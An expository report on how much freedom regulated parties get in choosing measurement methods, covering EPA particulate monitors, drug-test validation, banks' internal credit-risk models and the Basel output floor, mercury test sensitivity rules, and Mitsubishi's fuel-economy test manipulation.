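Many approved monitors read higher than reference samplers. The best-documented examples are Teledyne's T640 and T640x, light-scattering monitors approved in 2016. States reported data from about 30 of them in 2017 and about 400 in 2023. They needed little maintenance and gave precise, frequent readings. But they read about 20 percent above reference samplers at the same sites, and higher still in smoke from fires, according to EPA (2024).

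Khan, Emerson and Mentz (2024), in *Evaluation of Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Concentrations Measured by Collocated Federal Reference*, studied approved continuous monitors of several makes at 276 stations. Before any correction, the average bias was 22 percent overall, 28 percent for light scattering monitors and 12 percent for beta radiation monitors. A few very high readings seem to have raised the beta average, because the median bias for beta monitors made by Met One was under 1 percent. The researchers work for a body funded by the forest products industry, which benefits from lower readings, but the EPA's figures for the Teledyne monitors are similar.

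Teledyne developed a correction, which the EPA approved in 2023 and applied to past data in 2024. Hanley (2024), in *PM2.5 FRM and FEM Network and Method Update*, gives the EPA's national averages for 2021 to 2023. He compares each monitor with the reference samplers that state, local and tribal agencies run, and with portable reference samplers the EPA uses for audits.

| Monitor | Bias against agencies' reference samplers | Bias against audit samplers |
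|---|---|---|
| Met One BAM 1020 (beta) | +4.0% | −3.0% |
| Met One BAM 1022 (beta) | −2.0% | −7.6% |
| Teledyne T640, uncorrected | +25.4% | +10.8% |
| Teledyne T640, corrected in the field | +8.9% | +9.8% |
| Teledyne T640, past data recalculated | +5.8% | −5.2% |
| Thermo 5014i (beta) | +14.8% | +11.5% |

Approved monitors therefore do not all err in the same direction. Whether the recalculated Teledyne data are too high or too low depends on which reference samplers they are compared with, because the agencies' reference samplers read 6 percent below the audit samplers, although both follow the reference method.

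Georgia's state regulator argues that monitors should match the agencies' samplers, even if those samplers read low. Most of the health studies behind the limit relied on them, so the limit already reflects any bias they have. If this argument for keeping the method that produced the original data is right, the first column of figures is the one that matters.

On average, the corrected T640 meets the EPA's goal of no more than 10 percent bias in either direction. But Georgia EPD (2026) compared 68,096 pairs of readings from 217 sites and found that many monitors still read more than 10 percent high after the correction. The NR3 Coalition's *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026) puts the number at 68 sites, or 31 percent, with an average bias of 6.4 percent across all sites. The coalition represents manufacturers who would gain from lower readings, but its figures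 come from Georgia's analysis, and its average is close to Hanley's.

Part of the problem seems to be the form of the correction. In cool weather, the software subtracts a fixed 1.861 micrograms from any reading above 10, so a reading of 30 becomes 28.1. Georgia found that the error grows with the reading and that multiplying by about 0.813 works better, which would turn 30 into 24.4. EPA (2024) defended the correction by saying that it had improved agreement at significantly more sites, which is compatible with a third of the sites still being too far off.

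Georgia also tested how much one setting matters. The T640's manual requires a humidity control setting of 35 percent. At a site in Macon in 2025, a T640 with that setting read 14.6 percent above the reference sampler, while a second one set to 5 percent read 15.0 percent below it. A rule that approved the instrument but did not specify the setting would let the operator choose between these results.

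In *RFC 26002* (2026), AAPCA, an association of state and local air agencies, said that the EPA's designation is "generally the sole assurance" agencies have that a monitor performs comparably. It reported widespread concern that an area could fail the new annual limit on Teledyne readings when it would have passed on reference readings. Agencies were moving away from the monitors, and Georgia had gone back to relying on reference samplers at almost all the sites where it had T640s. The states had chosen monitors that made their own air look worse, so this was hardly method shopping. Convenience and cost seem to have mattered more to them than the result.

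### The EPA's plan of 1997

The EPA had once hoped to use performance criteria much more widely. In October 1997 it announced a "performance-based measurement system" for its air, water and waste programmes, "to the extent feasible". Most of these programmes then prescribed particular methods. Anyone with a better method generally needed the agency to change its regulations, and the EPA's *Flexible Approaches to Environmental Measurement* (2009) acknowledges that this sometimes took several years after the agency had finished evaluating the method. The EPA later listed the plan's aims as cutting the cost of monitoring, encouraging new technology, introducing new methods faster and improving the quality of the science. Laboratories could still use the existing methods.

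Even within the EPA, it was hard to agree on a uniform system. Environmental Protection's *Progress toward implementation* (2000) reports that the group planning it first proposed a single approach for everyone. The programme offices resisted strongly because each worked under different laws. The group then settled on common goals and let each office decide how to meet them. The EPA later concluded that "one size fits all" had not worked for programmes with such different tasks and legal powers.

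There was also a technical obstacle. In *Flexible Approaches to Environmental Measurement* (2008), EPA still thought it might be possible to write criteria that did not depend on the technique, but it said that a single procedure for proving that every present and future method met them was "simply not possible." The mercury and particle tests, for example, need different procedures. An analyst can check a mercury method on water of known content, but nobody can add a known amount of fine particles to the air over a city, so a manufacturer has to run instruments side by side in different climates and seasons.

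The EPA drew a general rule from this: "The more general a measurement requirement, the more specific a validation process must be." A detailed procedure needs almost no validation because it usually includes the necessary checks. But if the requirement is only to be accurate within 10 percent, someone must prove that each method meets it, and the regulator must judge the proof. Criteria therefore replace the work of prescribing a method with the work of verifying many. If the verification falls short, the method's users face the consequences later. Approving an air monitor requires at least 115 days of comparison, but Georgia needed tens of thousands of paired readings to show how the Teledyne monitors behaved across the country.

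### The reply from supporters of criteria

In a 2008 statement, which it reaffirmed in 2015, the EPA conceded that many of its measurement requirements were still more specific than necessary. It promised to loosen them as time and resources allowed, and to assess alternative methods quickly.

A supporter of criteria can also argue that the Teledyne case shows that the criteria were too loose. A test that tolerates a 20 percent error at the annual limit will let through monitors with errors that large. In 2022 the EPA's scientific advisers suggested tightening the agreement required for approval, or letting states work out their own corrections. The EPA has since changed its rules to let manufacturers calibrate monitors against the reference samplers that agencies routinely run. Met One's monitors also qualified as equivalent, and on average they read within a few percent of those samplers.

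Users don't each have to repeat the whole verification. One manufacturer's tests covered a monitor that states later installed at hundreds of sites. Under the fuel rules, once a standards body has studied a method, each laboratory has less to prove.

The reference method also has drawbacks. Laboratories take two to four weeks to report a filter result, which is too late to warn anyone about smoke. Most reference samplers run only one day in three. In 2023, reference samplers produced 63,204 days of data from 455 sites, or about 139 days per site, according to Hanley. Continuous monitors produced 301,071 days from 862 sites, or about 349 per site. A monitor that runs every day with a small, known bias may describe a city's air better than an unbiased sampler that misses two days in three.

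But someone has to know the bias, and Georgia could calculate it only where agencies had kept a reference sampler next to the new monitor. Those samplers are becoming scarcer. The most common model was in use at 733 sites in 2017 and 417 in 2023.

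## The case for letting the tested party choose its method and defend it

Georgia could compare its air monitors with reference samplers, but the maker of a new medicine has no official method against which to compare its own. The pharmacopoeias contain no monograph for a molecule that has never been on sale, and often nobody outside the company has worked with it. The company therefore devises its own tests of strength and purity, and the regulator approves or rejects them along with the medicine.

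Large banks have a similar freedom. With their supervisor's permission, they can estimate the risk of their own loans, and these estimates help determine how much capital the law requires them to hold. In both fields, lawmakers assume that the regulated party knows its product best, and they require it to justify its method. Unlike Codex, the regulator has no fixed table of performance figures to apply, so it has to judge the justification.

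### Tests for a new medicine

Suppose a company has developed a tablet containing a new drug. It knows which impurities its manufacturing process leaves behind and how the drug breaks down in storage. An outsider would have to discover both before writing a useful test.

Two guidelines from ICH, the body through which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical requirements, cover the company's work. One of them, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), took effect in June 2024 and deals with designing the test. A company can follow a traditional approach or an "enhanced" one. A key element of the enhanced approach, according to Premier Research's *What You Need to Know About ICH Q14 and ICH Q2(R2)*, is the analytical target profile, a summary of the characteristics the test should have. For the tablet, the profile might say that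 the test must measure between 40 and 60 milligrams of the drug to within 2 percent, even when breakdown products are present. The company then looks for a technique that can do this.

Next, the company has to validate the test. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) makes the company responsible for designing the validation study. Before starting, the company writes a protocol stating the test's purpose, the characteristics the study will check and the criteria for passing.

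One of these characteristics is specificity, meaning that other substances in the tablet do not distort the result. Suppose the test measures how much ultraviolet light a solution absorbs, and the drug's main breakdown product absorbs just as much as the drug. An old tablet that had lost 8 percent of its drug would still read 100 percent. To rule this out, the company can age tablets under harsh conditions, or add known breakdown products to fresh ones, and show that the test measures only the intact drug. It can also compare the results with those of a second method that works on a different principle.

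The company must also show that the test is accurate over the range where it will be used. For a test of strength, this is typically 80 to 120 percent of the declared content, or 40 to 60 milligrams here. The company could mix the tablet's other ingredients with 40, 50 or 60 milligrams of pure drug, prepare each mixture three times and measure how much of the drug the test recovers. It then reports the average recovery with a confidence interval. These nine results can also show how closely repeated measurements agree, and further runs show whether the result changes with the day, the analyst or the instrument. A test for impurities must be able to quantify any amount large enough to be reportable, so that the company cannot hide an impurity by using an insensitive method.

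The guideline recommends many minimum amounts of data but sets no general figure for how accurate a test must be. The company proposes the figure, and the regulator decides whether it is strict enough for that medicine. The company does not usually have to show that other laboratories would get the same results, since a new medicine's test may only ever be run in one or two places. Codex, by contrast, relies on trials in several laboratories because anyone may use its methods.

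A constant bias in the company's method can also do less harm here than elsewhere. Suppose the method reads 3 percent low, and the company used it to test its clinical trial batches. Those batches read 3 percent low too, so a later batch with the same reading contains the same dose. If a pharmacopoeia later publishes a monograph, its official method will settle disputes.

Approval limits the company's freedom to switch methods. A change may require partial or full revalidation, and some changes need the regulator's involvement. *The Role of Enhanced Analytical Procedure Development in Facilitating Post-Approval Changes* presents a case study in which a company proposes which elements of its method should be "established conditions", which it may not change without going back to the regulator. The company must also justify this list.

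### One loan, two capital requirements

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that its shareholders have invested or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. International standards, which supervisors agree in the Basel Committee, set the basic minimum as a share of the bank's loans and other assets, weighted by risk. For a single loan:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

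Suppose a bank lends €10 million, without collateral, to a company that has no credit rating. Under the standard approach, the risk weight is 100 percent, so the bank needs €800,000 of capital. Since the Basel II reform of 2007, a bank with permission can instead estimate the probability that the borrower will default within a year and enter it into a formula in the rules. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022), a study of German banks, gives figures for a typical loan. At the median default probability in its data, 0.38 percent, the risk weight falls to about 65 percent and the required capital to €519,000. The bank can use the remaining €281,000 to support other loans.

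In the simpler version of this approach, the bank estimates only the probability that a borrower will default. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at that point.

The argument for internal models is that the standard approach treats very different borrowers alike. For every €10 million lent, a bank needs €800,000 in capital whether the borrower is a solid engineering firm or an unrated company close to collapse. The weaker company pays more interest, so the rule gives the bank a reason to prefer it. With internal models, the safest quarter of the German loans required about €190,000 and the riskiest quarter about €1.35 million. Banks also know things that a supervisor writing a general formula does not, such as how well a borrower is managed.

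Supervisors tried to prevent banks from using models selectively. A German bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined each model before approving it. Approval then covered a whole portfolio, such as all loans to small firms, and the bank could not move individual loans in or out. With few exceptions, it had to move all its portfolios to models, typically within five years, so it couldn't keep the standard approach wherever that gave a lower capital requirement.

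Unlike a flat risk weight, even an honest model estimate rises in a crisis because borrowers become riskier, so banks need more capital just when it is scarce and expensive. *Lending in a Crisis under Model-Based Regulation* (Fiordelisi, Fusi and colleagues, 2026) found that banks with internal models cut lending more sharply as they approached the regulatory minimum, and that this affected the wider economy.

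### The German banks' estimates

Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, only 45 adopted internal models, but these accounted for about half of the loans. Approval was gradual, so for a time a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some portfolios but not for others that were still awaiting approval. The bank had to report default probabilities for both, which made it possible to compare them.

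Some firms borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, but only the bank with the approved portfolio could reduce its capital requirement by giving a lower number. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than estimates that did not. If the 0.38 percent in the example above was too low by that much, the bank should have had between €585,000 and €609,000 of capital for the loan instead of €519,000.

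The estimates were also too low compared with what happened later. From 2008 to 2012, banks gave loans in approved portfolios an average default probability of 1.8 percent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of them defaulted each year. For loans awaiting approval, the average estimate was 2.6 percent and the yearly default rate was between 1.9 and 2.6 percent. The error was largest for the loans that seemed safest:

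| Default probability reported by the bank | Actual default rate divided by reported probability | Capital per €100 lent, using reported probability | Capital per €100 lent, using actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues estimate that using the actual default rates would have raised the banks' requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. This is a rough calculation, and the period included a recession, when more firms than usual default. But the banks' default estimates for these loans remained too low during the recovery, while their estimates for loans awaiting approval did not.

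The models that supervisors had approved were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. But a model can rank borrowers well and still give all of them default probabilities that are too low, and the capital requirement depends on the probabilities themselves.

The reform also led banks with models to increase their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks. The increase was largest for firms with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended, but the banks understated risk most for those same firms.

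### Gaming, optimism or weak supervision

Banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from doing so. The formula is steepest at low default probabilities, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital, and banks understated risk most in that range. Banks gave the same firm lower estimates if they had little capital to spare or depended more heavily on lending for their income. In the group with the most capital, the estimates were not too low. Larger banks understated risk less than smaller ones, which is harder to explain by incentives. Behn and colleagues suggest that larger banks may have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

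The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio won approval, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. In 2009, estimates fell short of actual default rates by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. In 2010, the difference was about 1 point. A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but some of the inputs required judgement. A loan officer who doubted a firm's managers could leave those doubts out of the assessment. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud, and leaving out such doubts is closer to method shopping.

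What economists call the winner's curse could also make the recorded estimates too low, without anyone trying to mislead the supervisor. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a firm's default probability at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 percent, and the true figure is 0.5 percent. Their estimates are right on average, but the bank with the lowest one needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. The credit register then records that bank's estimate of 0.3 percent.

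Behn and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because banks charged more interest on loans in approved portfolios (8.8 percent on average, against 7.9 percent for the others). A bank that really thought its borrowers were safer would normally charge them less. This is good evidence that the banks knew about the risk, but the register does not record interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them from repayments and firms' accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Rates also reflect risk less closely where banks face little competition.

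American banks' estimates look more reliable in one respect. Large banks report default probabilities to the Federal Reserve for corporate loans above $1 million, and these help predict which borrowers will default even after allowing for the interest rate and other observable features of the loan. The estimates could still all be too low, as the German ones were. American banks may also have less reason to understate risk, because they must meet the higher of the standard and model-based capital requirements, so a low estimate saves no capital when the standard requirement is higher.

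Another possible cause is weak supervision. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) found that banks had to increase their regulatory capital when a new European supervisor took over some of them from national authorities. This suggests that the low requirements were partly due to how national supervisors had applied the rules. The European Central Bank's 2013 review of 25 German banks suggests the same. It led them to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans, and Behn and colleagues found that the increase tended to be larger at banks with more of their lending under internal models.

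### What the regulator has to be able to do

A medicines regulator can run the company's test on tablets it has bought or on a sample of known content. A bank supervisor cannot check a default probability of 0.4 percent on a single loan, because the estimate is compatible with the borrower either defaulting or not.

Even defaults across a whole portfolio may reveal little about whether a bank's estimates are accurate. Suppose a bank has 200 loans and reports a default probability of 0.4 percent for each, but the true figure is 0.8 percent. The bank would then expect an average of 0.8 defaults a year, when the true average is 1.6. If defaults are independent, the chance of at most one default in a given year is still about 52 percent, and that result would give the supervisor no reason to object. Behn and colleagues could detect the error because they analysed 45 banks together over five years.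 The supervisors assessed hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans.

Outcomes can correct a bad method only if someone collects enough of them. German banks had to validate their models every year and adjust any that did not fit actual defaults or losses, but this did not eliminate the error during the study period. Supervisors usually compared average estimates with average defaults, so a bank could understate the risk of its safest borrowers and overstate that of its riskiest ones by the same amount. The average would be right, but the bank would need less capital because the capital requirement rises more steeply with risk when risk is low. An outside estimate can help. The German banks seem to have understated risk less for the few firms with an agency credit rating, where a supervisor could easily have noticed a discrepancy.

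The regulated party also has to commit to its method before it knows the results. A drug company sets its validation criteria in advance, and the approved test then applies to batches it has not yet made. Banks also committed to their models in advance, but they still had some discretion over the inputs for each new loan. When they chose those inputs, they could see how a lower estimate would reduce their capital requirement.

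### The output floor

Later Basel reforms limit how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. The main limit is the output floor. Under the British version, described in Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?*, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model total) and (72.5% × standard total)

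Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard approach and €60 billion under its own models. The floor raises the second figure to €72.5 billion, so the basic 8 percent requirement rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. If the models had given €80 billion, the floor would have had no effect. Because the floor applies to the total, an individual loan can keep a risk weight of 65 percent as long as other assets bring the total up to the floor.

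A supervisor can apply the floor without deciding whether a bank built its model honestly. But if the floor is €72.5 billion, a bank whose true figure is €90 billion can still understate it by €17.5 billion. If the true figure is €60 billion, the bank must hold more capital than its risk justifies, and replacing a risky unrated borrower with a safer one doesn't reduce that requirement, because the standard approach gives both the same weight. The floor therefore removes some of the sensitivity to risk that was the reason for using models.

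The United Kingdom will phase in the floor from 1 January 2027 until 2030. The Bank of England's *PS1/26* (2026) says the floor will put firms on a more equal footing. New rules for internal models of trading losses will follow in 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026).

The European Union has already started phasing in the floor. Its Capital Requirements Regulation, as amended in 2024, set the floor at 50 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026, and raises it in steps to 72.5 percent in 2030. But until the end of 2032, banks may calculate the floor using a risk weight of 65 percent, instead of 100, for unrated companies with a default probability of no more than 0.5 percent. Banks estimate this probability themselves, so the strength of the floor partly depends on the kind of estimate it was meant to guard against. In the German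 data, the largest errors were also among loans with low reported default probabilities.

The American rule that large banks must meet the higher of the two requirements works like a floor of 100 percent. In March 2026, regulators proposed replacing both calculations with a single "expanded risk-based approach". This would end the model-based approach to credit risk, as Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* explains. Banks could still use internal models for trading risk, but only with supervisory approval and if the models proved sound for each trading desk, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

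Abandoning internal models would not necessarily make the rules stricter. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* says that the proposal would generally reduce the capital that the affected banks need. The rules were not yet final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected the Fed to approve them by year-end (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

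## How far can the choice of method change the verdict, and do firms use it?

German banks gave the same borrowers markedly lower default estimates when a low estimate saved them capital. Supporters of prescribed methods would expect firms in other fields to behave similarly, while supporters of free choice would expect most firms to pick a method because it is cheap, familiar or suited to the product. They also disagree about how much harm a self-interested choice can do. Simple calculations can show how far the choice of method can change a result. It is harder to find out how often firms take advantage of this, but American water permits and a Japanese carmaker provide some evidence.

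### An insensitive method

Suppose a sewage works discharges water containing 150 nanograms of mercury per litre, 12.5 times the state's criterion of 12 for protecting aquatic life. The result it reports depends on which approved method its laboratory uses. The minimum levels below come from *Analytical Methods for Mercury in National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Permits* (Hanlon, 2007), a memo by the head of the EPA's wastewater office.

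| Method | Year of EPA approval | Minimum level (ng/L) | Report for water containing 150 ng/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245.1 and 245.2 | 1974 | 200 | Not detected |
| 1631E | 2002 | 0.5 | About 150 |
| 245.7 | 2007 | 5 | About 150 |

The largest discharge a method can miss, as a multiple of the criterion, is the method's minimum level divided by the criterion. For the 1974 methods and a criterion of 12, this is 200 ÷ 12, or about 17. Many states also had a human health criterion of 50, which gives a multiple of 4. In the Great Lakes Basin, where the wildlife criterion is 1.3, the multiple is about 154.

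Repeating the test with an old method doesn't help, because the laboratory will keep reporting the same result. If the test is for a permit application, the result can also affect whether the works gets a mercury limit at all. An alert official would notice the method and ask for better data because, as Hanlon points out, "not detected" by Method 245.1 shows only that the level is below 200. A busy official might take it to mean that there is no mercury.

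### An imprecise method

An imprecise method can also protect a violator if the regulator gives firms the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the limit is 100 and a product's true value is 108, so the product breaks the law. An inspector records a violation only when the measured result exceeds the limit by more than twice the standard uncertainty (the measurement uncertainty expressed as one standard deviation).

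If the standard uncertainty is 2, the inspector fails any result above 100 + 2 × 2 = 104. Results for this product average 108, which is two standard deviations above that threshold. With normally distributed results, the inspector catches the violation about 98 percent of the time.

If the standard uncertainty is 8, the threshold rises to 100 + 2 × 8 = 116. That is one standard deviation above 108, and only about 16 percent of results are higher. In general:

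chance of catching the violation = Φ(excess over the limit ÷ standard uncertainty − 2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. With a standard uncertainty of 4, the chance would be Φ(8 ÷ 4 − 2), or 50 percent.

The imprecise method benefits violators but gives honest firms no extra protection. A product exactly at the limit fails about 2 percent of the time with either method, because the threshold is always two standard deviations from the limit.

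The opposite decision rule reverses the incentive. Suppose a product with a true value of 92 passes only if its result is below the limit of 100 by at least twice the standard uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 2, the result must be below 96, which will happen about 98 percent of the time. If the uncertainty is 8, the result must be below 84, and the chance of passing falls to 16 percent. A firm then has good reason to pay for a precise method. But a lawful product can fail simply because no precise method exists.

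Frequent testing also helps. An inspector who uses the method with an uncertainty of 8 for monthly tests of the product whose true value is 108 has about an 87 percent chance of catching at least one violation in a year. But with the same monthly tests, a firm exactly at the limit would have a 24 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Both figures assume that each month's error is independent. If the method always reads low, a year of tests will be little better than a single test.

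Performance criteria cap the spread of results, but the cap can be generous. For a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram, Codex sets the cap at 32 percent. If an inspector used that figure as the standard uncertainty, food containing one and a half times the limit would fail only about a third of the time.

### Running the test again

A firm that wants a low result can also run a sound test more often than necessary and keep the lowest results. Suppose it makes five runs, with independent, normally distributed errors, and reports the average of the lowest three. On average, the lowest result will be 1.16 standard deviations below the true mean, the next 0.50 below and the middle one equal to it, so the reported figure will average 0.55 standard deviations below the true mean. With more runs, the lowest three tend to be even lower. The last column below assumes that a single run has a standard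 deviation of 3 percent of the true value.

| Number of runs | Average of the lowest three, in standard deviations below the true mean | Understatement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 3.2% |
| 33 | 1.72 | 5.2% |
| 70 | 2.05 | 6.2% |

The gain grows slowly with the number of runs, so a firm gets much of it from the first ten. Making many runs is fine if the firm uses them all. The average of all 33 would be a very good measurement, with a standard error of only about 0.5 percent, but discarding 30 of them makes the result a bad one.

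Checking that the three reported results agree would not expose this selection. The highest and lowest of three ordinary runs differ by about 1.7 standard deviations on average, while the lowest three of 33 typically lie within 0.7 standard deviations of each other. The selected results therefore look more precise than unselected ones.

### Choosing the best of several methods

The same reasoning applies to a firm that tries several methods and reports the most favourable result. If the methods are equally good and their errors are independent, the lowest result is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true value with two methods, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

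Suppose the limit is 100, the true value is 104 and each method has a standard deviation of 4. This time any result below 100 passes. A firm that commits to one method has a 16 percent chance of passing. If it tries five, the lowest result will average 99.4 (104 − 1.16 × 4), and the chance that at least one is below 100 is 58 percent. None of the methods is biased, so a regulator who examined the chosen one would find nothing wrong with it.

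Real methods often share errors, for example because laboratories prepare the sample in the same way or take it from the same unrepresentative sack, so their results differ less. If the errors of every pair of methods have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from choosing among them is half as large, and the lowest of the five results averages 101.7.

How much a firm gains from choosing its method also depends on whether the differences between methods last. If a method read low because of random error, it probably won't do so next time, and the firm has to try all five again. But if it reads low because it recovers less of the substance, the firm can choose it once and benefit from then on. A rule that makes firms commit to a method in advance therefore stops them from running several tests and picking the lowest result, but they can still commit to a method they know reads low.

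Selecting the lowest runs reduces a firm's result more when the method is noisy, because the reduction is proportional to the standard deviation. A firm that keeps the lowest three of ten runs lowers its result by about 2 units if the standard deviation is 2, and by about 8.5 if it is 8.

### The "sufficiently sensitive" rule

At first, American dischargers had only insensitive methods available. In the mid-1990s, according to the EPA, some water quality criteria were up to 280 times lower than its approved methods could measure. The EPA developed Method 1631 to measure mercury at these levels and proposed it in 1998. But the older methods stayed on the approved list, and laboratories could "use any approved test method" to determine compliance, according to EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Measurement of* mercury in water.

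Some states limited this choice themselves. Florida adopted the new method in 2003. The Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *Low-Level Mercury Method* requires permit applicants and holders to use Method 1631E when the relevant mercury standard is below 200 nanograms per litre, because Method 245.1 is not useful below that level.

The EPA expected applicants to choose a sensitive enough method but did not require it. In a 2007 memo, Hanlon strongly recommended that permitting authorities treat an application without data from such a method as incomplete, but the memo was not binding. Some state authorities doubted that the regulations clearly allowed them to prescribe a method. The EPA believed the regulations did, but in 2010 it proposed adding a requirement to use sensitive enough methods to the rules for all pollutants, and it did so in 2014.

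Under the definition in the final rule, an approved method is sufficiently sensitive if it meets any one of three conditions:

- **Its minimum level is at or below the water quality criterion or permit limit.** For a mercury criterion of 12, Methods 1631E and 245.7 both qualify.
- **Its minimum level is above the criterion, but the discharge contains enough of the pollutant for the method to measure it.** This condition covers permit applications only. Method 245.1 would qualify for a discharge containing 300 nanograms per litre, because the authority would still learn what it needed to know.
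- **It has the lowest minimum level of all the approved methods.** This covers pollutants that no approved method can measure at the level of the criterion.

The first condition means that a discharger doesn't always need the most sensitive method. Under the second, an insensitive method is risky because the laboratory learns whether it qualifies only by using it. In Hanlon's example, the criterion is 2 nanograms per litre. A result of 5 or more from Method 245.7 is acceptable, but "not detected" is not, because the true level could still be between 2 and 5. The applicant would then have to test again with Method 1631E. An applicant can no longer rely on a negative result from a method that could not have found a violation, unless no approved method is more sensitive.

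Dischargers still have some discretion. Other substances in a sample can interfere with a test, so an applicant may use a minimum level specific to its own wastewater instead of the published one. For example, a plant with very dirty water might show that a method with a published minimum level of 5 can reach only 40 in its wastewater. To limit abuse, the EPA says the laboratory should be able to show that it made a reasonable effort to remove the interference. The agency reports that many laboratories reach the published levels in difficult samples.

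### Industry's objections

The EPA received 25 comment letters on the proposal, mostly from public sewage works and industry organisations. Several commenters said that accuracy, precision and the ability to distinguish one substance from another should be considered as well as sensitivity. The EPA replied that it had already assessed these properties when it approved the methods. This is reasonable for ordinary wastewater, but a method that performed well in the approval studies can still fail in an unusual sample.

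One example concerned two ways of measuring organic pollutants. Gas chromatography alone can have the lower detection limit, but combining it with mass spectrometry identifies the pollutant more reliably. A factory could have an honest reason to prefer the less sensitive combined method, since gas chromatography alone might mistake a harmless substance for the pollutant. The EPA said that the factory may use the combined method if that method's minimum level is below the permit limit. Otherwise, the factory must try to clean up the sample and document the false positives before the authority accepts the combined method.

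Commenters also said that many industrial sites could not follow the clean sampling procedures for Method 1631. At the low concentrations the method measures, traces of mercury from the equipment or the air can contaminate a sample. The Florida Department of Environmental Protection warns that automatic samplers have done this. It recommends testing blanks alongside the samples, but does not let a permit holder subtract the mercury found in a field blank from its reported result.

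The EPA answered that sewage works receiving industrial wastewater had eliminated apparent violations by adopting clean sampling. This showed that clean sampling was practical, but it also suggests that sample contamination had caused some of the violations found by the sensitive method. A works that preferred Method 245.1 might therefore have been avoiding false findings of violation as well as true ones. The final rule lets a permit holder use a less sensitive approved method if it documents why clean sampling is impossible at its site.

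Another concern was that a better method could make an old limit stricter. Supporters of reference methods also make this argument. Some permits require "zero discharge" or "no detect". Suppose an authority chose "no detect" because a treatment process brought a pollutant below 10 units, the detection limit at the time. A new method that can detect 0.1 units would put every plant using that process in violation. The EPA decided that the authority may then keep the old method, but that it should use the new one if the treatment should remove the pollutant entirely.

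The agency did not accept that testing would cost much more. It compared published prices and generally found little difference between approved methods for the same pollutant. These prices leave out some costs, such as labour and quality control, and a plant that has to learn clean sampling may pay more. But the similar prices make it less likely that dischargers kept using insensitive methods mainly to save on laboratory fees.

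The EPA did not count how many dischargers had used an insensitive method, or how many had done so to hide a pollutant. It acknowledged that a more sensitive method might reveal pollutants that had gone undetected, and that some plants would then need more treatment to meet their existing limits. But it said it did "not have data" to predict where or how often this would happen. The rule is therefore evidence that firms could shop for methods, but it doesn't show how many did. The agency was probably still right to close off the opportunity, because the public is no better protected when a discharger overlooks mercury by accident than when it does so deliberately.

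### Mitsubishi's coasting tests

The evidence about Mitsubishi Motors is much better, because government inspectors examined the company's software and test records. In Japan's official fuel economy test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as the road and air would, and the carmaker supplies the figure for this resistance. If the figure is too low, the engine does less work and the car seems to use less fuel.

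The law sets out how to measure resistance, and Mitsubishi Motors' *当社製車両の燃費試験における不正行為に係わる特別調査委員会の調査報告内容公表のお知らせ* (2016), the report of an outside committee that investigated the company, describes the procedure. For a set speed such as 60 kilometres per hour, a driver takes the car above that speed, puts it in neutral and lets it coast, and the tester times how long it takes to slow from 65 to 55. They repeat this for set speeds from 20 to 90, at least three times in each direction. In each direction, the longest time may be no more than 1.1 times the shortest. The tester then calculates the resistance from the average time.

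From 1991, Mitsubishi used a different method for nearly all its models. Its engineers let the car coast down from a high speed, typically 150 kilometres per hour, and recorded its speed continuously, as they already did when developing new cars. According to the committee, they wanted to reuse their development data and found the legal method tedious because they had to correct every run for the weather and repeat the runs until the times agreed closely enough. The committee found no evidence that senior staff had ordered the change, which seems to have begun as a way to save work.

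In 2011 the company wrote a manual for the legal method. The accompanying software allowed at most ten runs. In June 2012 the performance-testing department removed this cap and made the software select the three runs with the lowest resistance, without telling senior management. These details come from *燃費・排出ガス試験に係る不正行為への対応について（追加指示）* (Ishii, 2016), an inspection report that Japan's transport minister sent to the company.

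On 20 April 2016, Mitsubishi admitted that it had manipulated fuel economy data for four minicars and had used the wrong coasting method. Four days earlier, its engineers had started remeasuring nine other models, this time by the legal method but with the 2012 software. On 28 April, the government's testing body told the engineers that, in its own measurements of the minicars, it would make about five runs and use the three around the median.

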